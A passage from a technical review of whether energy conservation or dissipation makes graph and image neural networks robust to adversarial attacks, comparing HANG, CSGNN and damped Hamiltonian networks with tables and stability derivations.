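| 60 and 20 | 78.37% | 79.05% | 77.48% | 78.28% |
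| 100 and 60 | 74.25% | 76.74% | 73.23% | 76.01% |
| 120 and 80 | 71.01% | 70.69% | 73.63% | 18.21% |
| 140 and 100 | 69.72% | 59.75% | 72.05% | 59.47% |
| 200 and 160 | 66.01% | 29.58% | 68.44% | 16.69% |

HANG's accuracy declined gradually, while HANG-quad's dropped abruptly to below 20% under MetaGIA. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding Lyapunov stability helps only against small perturbations. The abrupt drop would fit with states escaping from wells, although injected nodes also change their shape.

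The MetaGIA column for HANG-quad also shows that the attack is unreliable. Accuracy rises from 18.21% to 59.47% when the budget grows from 120 to 140 nodes. An attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller attack, so the 59.47% reflects a failed search. Some of the high figures at smaller budgets could also reflect failed searches.

On PubMed, adversarial training raised HANG's accuracy under white-box PGD from 68.62% to 88.86% and lowered its clean accuracy by only half a point. GAT gained more, from 38.04% to 80.85%, but reached only 44.37% under white-box MetaGIA, compared with 88.61% for HANG.

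### Did the computed flow conserve energy?

The proof that H is constant applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, but Zhao and colleagues solved the equation with three explicit Euler steps of size 1, which do not conserve energy. For a simple oscillator with H = ½(q² + p²), each step turns (q, p) into (q + p, p − q) and doubles H, so after three steps the energy is eight times its starting value.

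HANG-quad's potential can make the error worse, because taking the norm of a sine gives its wells sharp corners. With H = p² + |sin q|, a state at q = p = 0.01 is almost at the bottom of a well, with energy 0.01, but the force there is close to its maximum. One Euler step of size 1 raises the energy to 1.01, above the barrier, and the next step carries the state out of the well.

These are toy energies, and a learned H may change slowly enough for large steps to be accurate. Measuring H before and after the flow would show whether it stays constant, but the paper doesn't report this. It does plot an energy other than H for the features of two nodes, and that energy stays fairly steady under HANG.

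A comparison of solvers, including symplectic Euler, gives indirect evidence. Symplectic Euler updates one of the two vectors first and uses the result to update the other. In the oscillator example, the energy fluctuates under this method but does not grow over time. The table shows results for plain HANG on Citeseer.

| Solver | No attack | PGD | TDGIA | MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 74.11% | 72.31% | 72.12% | 72.92% |
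| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 73.71% | 71.85% | 71.03% | 70.25% |
| Symplectic Euler | 71.35% | 70.57% | 71.79% | 71.56% |
| Dopri5 | 75.20% | 73.59% | 72.14% | 71.83% |

The choice of solver hardly affects robustness. Either all four solvers conserve the learned energy well enough, or HANG's robustness does not depend on conserving it.

### Other possible causes of the robustness

The definition of H may explain why the solver matters so little. In plain HANG, H is the Euclidean norm of a vector with one entry per node, so its derivative with respect to an entry is that entry divided by the norm. If the 2,708 entries for Cora have similar sizes, each derivative is only about 1/52. Every node then moves slowly unless training makes the weights correspondingly large. A slow flow would nearly conserve H under any solver, and would also give an injected node little influence on its neighbours.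 This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that HANG's performance is insensitive to T.

A network that ignored the edges entirely would be immune to injected nodes, because the attacker cannot alter the features of existing nodes. HANG-quad somewhat resembles such a network on Cora, where its clean accuracy is unusually low and its accuracy barely changes under attack. The comparison tables omit a classifier that uses only a node's own features, which would have been an informative baseline.

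But neither network ignores the edges entirely. HANG's clean accuracy on Cora is close to GCN's, which would be hard to achieve from features alone. HANG-quad collapses when the attacker injects enough nodes, and it does well on Polblogs, where the blogs have no features beyond their links.

The tanh in plain HANG may also help. An injected node with extreme features pushes tanh to where its slope is almost zero, which slows the flow at its neighbours instead of passing the features on. GRAND averages features directly and has no such limit. The paper does not isolate the effect of conservation, which would require attacking two versions with the same energy function, one with friction added to the momentum and one without.

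### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

HANG's results should be read with caution because several earlier graph defences proved less robust than first reported. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. They chose seven well-known defences before running any experiments and built an adaptive attack for each. All seven lost a large part of their reported gains, and most were little or no better than an undefended GCN. The seven included Pro-GNN, RGCN and SVD-GCN, which Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. HANG-quad outperformed these three on Polblogs, but their own robustness had been overstated.

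The attack on SVD-GCN is an example of such an attack. This defence replaces the graph with a simplified version, a low-rank approximation of its adjacency matrix, which removes many adversarial edges. Ordinary attacks use up their limited number of changes on edges that the approximation removes, and gradients through the approximation are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation during the attack with a smooth formula that estimates how much of each new edge will survive. They then tested the resulting edges on the unmodified defence, and its accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

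Many graph defences fail for a similar reason. As *GPromptShield* (2026) explains, they rely on a property that separates adversarial edges from genuine ones, such as dissimilar features at the two ends. An attacker can then search only among edges that look genuine by that measure. HANG doesn't filter edges, so this attack would not apply to it. Its potential weak points are the gradients through the flow and, in HANG-quad, the sine function.

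Mujkanovic and colleagues' method suggests how to attack it:

- Transfer attacks from a substitute without the Hamiltonian flow, as suggested earlier for GRAND and GraphBel.
- Try a gradient-free search that tests one edge at a time and keeps the most damaging change.
- Backpropagate through all the solver steps with second derivatives, using a loss based on the margin instead of cross-entropy.
- For HANG-quad, replace the sine with a smoother function while computing the attack, then test the result on the original network.

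*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* presents the first adaptive attacks on five types of graph transformer, a newer kind of graph network that uses attention to exchange information between nodes. But no independent group seems to have published an attack on HANG or HANG-quad, so the evidence for their robustness still comes almost entirely from the researchers who designed them.

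## Conservation and dissipation compared

The experiments on HANG do not show whether conserving energy made the network robust. A dissipative flow can shrink every perturbation of its state, while a Hamiltonian flow cannot. But whether the predicted label changes depends on the margin as well as the perturbation, and neither conservation nor dissipation controls both. Few experiments compare the two constraints directly. The closest comparisons test a Hamiltonian image classifier with and without damping, and a contractive graph network on the same attacked graphs as HANG.

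### Paired singular values

Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the final state (q, p) with respect to the starting state, whose singular values are the flow's stretching factors. Under dz/dt = J∇H(z), M starts as the identity matrix and follows

dM/dt = JSM,

where S is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of H. In Hamilton's equations, Jᵀ = −J and J² = −I, so

d/dt (MᵀJM) = MᵀSJᵀJM + MᵀJJSM = MᵀSM − MᵀSM = 0.

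MᵀJM therefore always equals its starting value, J, and rearranging gives M⁻¹ = J⁻¹MᵀJ. Multiplying by J or its inverse preserves lengths, so M⁻¹ has the same singular values as M. The singular values of M⁻¹ are also the reciprocals of those of M, so each singular value σ of M is paired with another equal to 1/σ.

A Hamiltonian flow that halves perturbations in one direction therefore doubles them in another. The finite-time exponent that Kuehn and Wöhrer use is never negative for a Hamiltonian flow, so the flow cannot be contractive. The proof still works if H changes over time, as it does in a network with different weights in each layer.

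If small random noise in the starting state is equally strong in every direction, a Hamiltonian flow does not reduce its average squared length. The flow multiplies that length by the average of the squared singular values, which come in pairs σ and 1/σ. For each pair this average is (σ² + 1/σ²)/2, which is never below 1.

### Three small flows

The table follows two perturbations of length 0.1 to t = 1.

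| Flow | Energy | Length of (0.1, 0) at t = 1 | Length of (0, 0.1) at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: dq/dt = p, dp/dt = −q | (q² + p²)/2, constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Saddle: dq/dt = q, dp/dt = −p | pq, constant | 0.27 | 0.037 |
| Uniform damping: dq/dt = −q, dp/dt = −p | (q² + p²)/2, decreasing | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The rotation and the saddle both conserve energy, but only the rotation preserves distances. Uniform damping shrinks every perturbation to 37% of its size, but it also shrinks a margin of 1 to 0.37. The margin is still ten times the perturbation, so the label is no harder to change.

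The saddle's effect on robustness depends on the classifier. If the boundary is q = 0, an input at (1, 0) moves to q = 2.7. Its margin grows by the same factor as a perturbation of q, so robustness stays the same. If the rule is "class 1 if p > q", an input at (0, 1) ends at (0, 0.37). Raising its starting q by 0.14 is enough to change the label, whereas without the flow it would take an increase of 1. As in the earlier linear examples, a retrained classifier could compensate.

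Friction can even make perturbations grow faster. Adding it to the saddle gives

dq/dt = q − p,  dp/dt = −p − q.

The energy pq now falls at the rate q² + p², so the flow is dissipative. Yet the worst perturbation of length 0.1 grows to 0.41 by t = 1, compared with 0.27 without friction. The energy has no minimum, and the state loses energy by moving away from the origin. Friction brings all trajectories together only if the energy also has a suitable shape.

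### Reading out only the position

The singular values describe the whole state, but HANG's classifier uses only the positions, so growth can occur in the momentum without affecting the classifier's input. With H = −pq, for example, q shrinks to 37% of its size by t = 1 while p grows 2.7 times. The full flow conserves energy, but its effect on q is the same as uniform damping. The perturbation and the margin in q shrink by the same factor, so the classifier gains no robustness.

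Zhao and colleagues also start each node with equal position and momentum. If both equal x and the state follows the rotation above, the position at time t is

q(t) = (cos t + sin t) · x.

A change of 0.1 in x moves the position by 0.14 at t = 1. At t ≈ 2.36 the same change has no effect on the position, because every input then has position 0 and the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. The length of the full state stays constant. Conservation therefore limits neither how much of an attack reaches the classifier nor how much useful information is lost on the way.

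### Adding damping to a Hamiltonian network

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, add damping to a learned Hamiltonian flow and make it strong enough to guarantee contraction. In the version they tested on images, the state z follows

dz/dt = (J − γI)∇H(z), with ∇H(z) = Kᵀσ(Kz + b) + κz.

K and b are learned, σ is a non-decreasing activation function, γ is the damping and κ is a small positive constant. With fixed weights, the energy falls at the rate γ‖∇H‖². The first part of the gradient has the same form as in a convex potential layer, so this energy is convex, unlike the saddle's energy. The term κz makes it curve upwards in every direction. Setting γ and κ to zero gives H-DNN, an earlier Hamiltonian network without damping.

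Even with a convex energy, weak friction may not be enough. If c₁ and c₂ are lower and upper bounds on the curvature of H, the contraction condition simplifies to

γ > (c₂ − c₁) / (2√(c₁c₂)).

When the curvature is the same in every direction, J only rotates perturbations, and any positive damping shrinks them. Uneven curvature makes J stretch some perturbations as well, so the damping γ must be large enough to outweigh the stretching. For example, γ must exceed 0.75 when the curvatures range from 1 to 4. Training changes the curvature, so Zakwan and colleagues recompute γ after each weight update.

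The guarantee applies to the differential equation but may not hold for the computed layers. In the image experiments, κ and c₁ were both 0.0004. If the largest singular value of K were 1, c₂ would be about 1 and γ would have to exceed 25. The networks used an Euler step size of 0.1, so with γ = 25, each step would multiply a perturbation by about 1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5 where the curvature is 1, increasing its size by half. Zakwan and colleagues do not report γ for these networks, and they leave solvers that preserve contraction to future work.

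The table gives the accuracy of the damped network, H-DNN and a residual network on MNIST images with random noise. The damped network and H-DNN have the same layers apart from γ and the tiny κ term, so comparing those two is nearly a test of damping alone. The Gaussian columns are labelled by noise variance, and the last column is for images with 20% of pixels turned black or white.

| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian, 0.05 | Gaussian, 0.2 | Salt and pepper, 20% |
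|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Residual | 97.01% | 63.00% | 52.56% | 42.02% |
| 4 | H-DNN | 94.60% | 31.12% | 26.65% | 23.83% |
| 4 | Damped | 92.38% | 81.30% | 77.69% | 63.84% |
| 8 | Residual | 97.28% | 32.99% | 30.56% | 28.11% |
| 8 | H-DNN | 95.17% | 60.80% | 49.88% | 45.62% |
| 8 | Damped | 89.01% | 86.33% | 81.85% | 72.18% |
| 12 | Residual | 96.86% | 39.13% | 34.04% | 29.80% |
| 12 | H-DNN | 95.23% | 26.79% | 23.53% | 22.75% |
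| 12 | Damped | 89.76% | 85.68% | 80.97% | 72.82% |

With the weaker Gaussian noise, damping raised accuracy by 26 to 59 percentage points, but it lowered clean accuracy by two to six points. The direction of the result fits the singular-value argument, since the undamped flow cannot reduce random noise on average. But that argument leaves out the margin, and the convolutional layer before the flow may already have made the noise uneven.

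The size of the gain is uncertain. H-DNN's accuracy goes from 31% with four layers to 61% with eight and 27% with twelve, which suggests large differences between training runs. Each figure is averaged over ten noisy copies of the test set, not over ten trained networks. Accuracy under noise also varied widely between runs for the unpenalised networks in the 2025 study by Zakwan and colleagues.

The 2022 paper also includes a toy problem with three training points per class in the plane, where the damped network classified all points correctly under any perturbation up to 0.7, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. On images, Zakwan and colleagues tested only random noise and left adversarial attacks to future work. Their later paper tested adversarial attacks on networks without the Hamiltonian structure, so it does not compare damped and undamped versions.

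### A graph network with contracting edges

*Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) introduces CSGNN, a graph network designed to resist attacks that change edges. CSGNN evolves the adjacency matrix A, which records the edges, together with the node features F, whereas GRAND and HANG evolve the features but leave the attacked edges as they are.

Each layer updates the edges by

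A + hσ(M(A)),

where h is the step size and M is a linear map with nine learned coefficients, k₁ to k₉, that treats all nodes alike. The first coefficient multiplies A itself. Eliasof and colleagues set it to

k₁ = α − (|k₂| + … + |k₉|), with α ≤ 0,

so that it outweighs the others. For small enough steps, the sum of the absolute differences between the clean and attacked matrices then cannot grow. At the start this sum simply counts the changed entries. If an attacker changes 100 edges in an undirected graph, for example, 200 entries differ, and the sum is at most 200 after every layer.

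The feature update resembles GRAND's diffusion, with learned matrices that mix the features. In one version, each update is a small step down a convex energy, so it cannot increase the distance between two sets of features if the edges are fixed. The main version is less constrained and may increase this distance.

Even if both updates are contractive on their own, the combination need not be. If the attacker changes the features by ε₁ and the edges by ε₂, the bound on the change in the final features is

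ε₁ + ε₂ · (h₁L₁ + h₂L₂ + …),

where hᵢ is the step size of layer i and Lᵢ measures how strongly the edges affect its features. Wrong edges can thus add to the error at every layer. Eliasof and colleagues also argue that the continuous version of the combined system contracts in a suitable norm. But their proof assumes that the feature flow shrinks every difference when the edges are fixed. If an attacker adds the same vector to the features of every node, the differences between nodes do not change, and the diffusion never removes the addition.

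### CSGNN and HANG on the same attacked graphs

Both groups tested their networks on graphs from the Pro-GNN study, which Metattack had altered before training. The table combines their results.

| Graph and edges altered | CSGNN | HANG | HANG-quad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs, none | 95.87% | 94.77% | 94.63% |
| Polblogs, 10% | 93.21% | 74.92% | 92.46% |
| Polblogs, 25% | 87.37% | 65.80% | 86.89% |
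| PubMed, none | 87.36% | 85.08% | 85.23% |
| PubMed, 25% | 86.63% | 85.06% | 84.99% |

On Polblogs with 25% of the edges altered, CSGNN was almost 22 points more accurate than plain HANG. It differed from HANG-quad by only half a point, far less than HANG-quad's standard deviation of 8.9 points across runs. Eliasof and colleagues' table doesn't show the 22-point gap because, for this graph, it gives only HANG-quad's figures, labelled "HANG". On PubMed, CSGNN's lead of about two points was present before the attack, which reduced its accuracy slightly more than HANG's.

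Injected nodes gave the opposite result. On Cora, CSGNN's accuracy fell from 73.76% to 49.65% under SPEIT and 49.28% under TDGIA. On Citeseer, it fell from 73.15% to 32.52% and 30.32%. HANG kept 79.76% accuracy on Cora and 72.12% on Citeseer under a transferred TDGIA attack. These tests used different attacked graphs and data splits, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. CSGNN's bound on the edges compares two matrices of the same size, so it does not cover attacks that add nodes.

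The networks differ in too many ways to attribute either result to conservation or dissipation. The following results for some variants of CSGNN, on Cora under Metattack, show which of its parts mattered.

| Network | No edges altered | 25% of edges altered |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.50% | 47.53% |
| CSGNN without edge updates | – | 70.25% |
| CSGNN with contractive feature updates | 82.79% | 72.27% |
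| CSGNN | 84.12% | 74.46% |

Most of the improvement over GCN remained when the edges stayed fixed. Forcing the feature updates to contract lowered accuracy under attack by about two points, but made almost no difference on Citeseer.

Eliasof and colleagues also examined 350 training runs with different settings on an attacked Cora graph. About 9% of the networks stretched distances by a factor of more than 1.2, and none of these exceeded 40% accuracy. They concluded that contraction or mild expansion improves robustness. But settings that make training fail could cause both the expansion and the low accuracy.

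CSGNN also outperformed several other defences on graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had attacked adaptively. Those attacks targeted earlier defences, so they were transfer attacks on CSGNN. The comparison did not include HANG.

### Energy-conserving image classifiers

SONet provides the clearest evidence on images, because its undamped blocks conserve an energy when solved exactly. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was far less accurate than an adversarially trained network, so conserving energy was not enough to make this classifier robust. There seems to be no comparable test of other Hamiltonian image classifiers with strong attacks.

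Certified networks can be compared without relying on the quality of an attack. At the smallest radius on CIFAR-10, the largest convex potential network, which is dissipative, certified slightly more images than the Cayley and SOC networks, whose layers preserve distances as the rotation does. But the networks also differ in size, and the comparison does not cover most Hamiltonian flows, which do not preserve distances.

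No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only a network's damping and measure its accuracy under attack. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) studies when damped oscillator networks can be trained, but not how they respond to adversarial inputs.

The network of Zakwan and colleagues would suit such a study because γ can vary without changing the form of the energy. The solver steps would have to be short enough for the damped layers to contract, and the attacks would need to include a gradient-free method and a margin-based loss. Measuring both the margins and the stretching would show whether damping reduces the attacker's effect more than it reduces the separation between classes.
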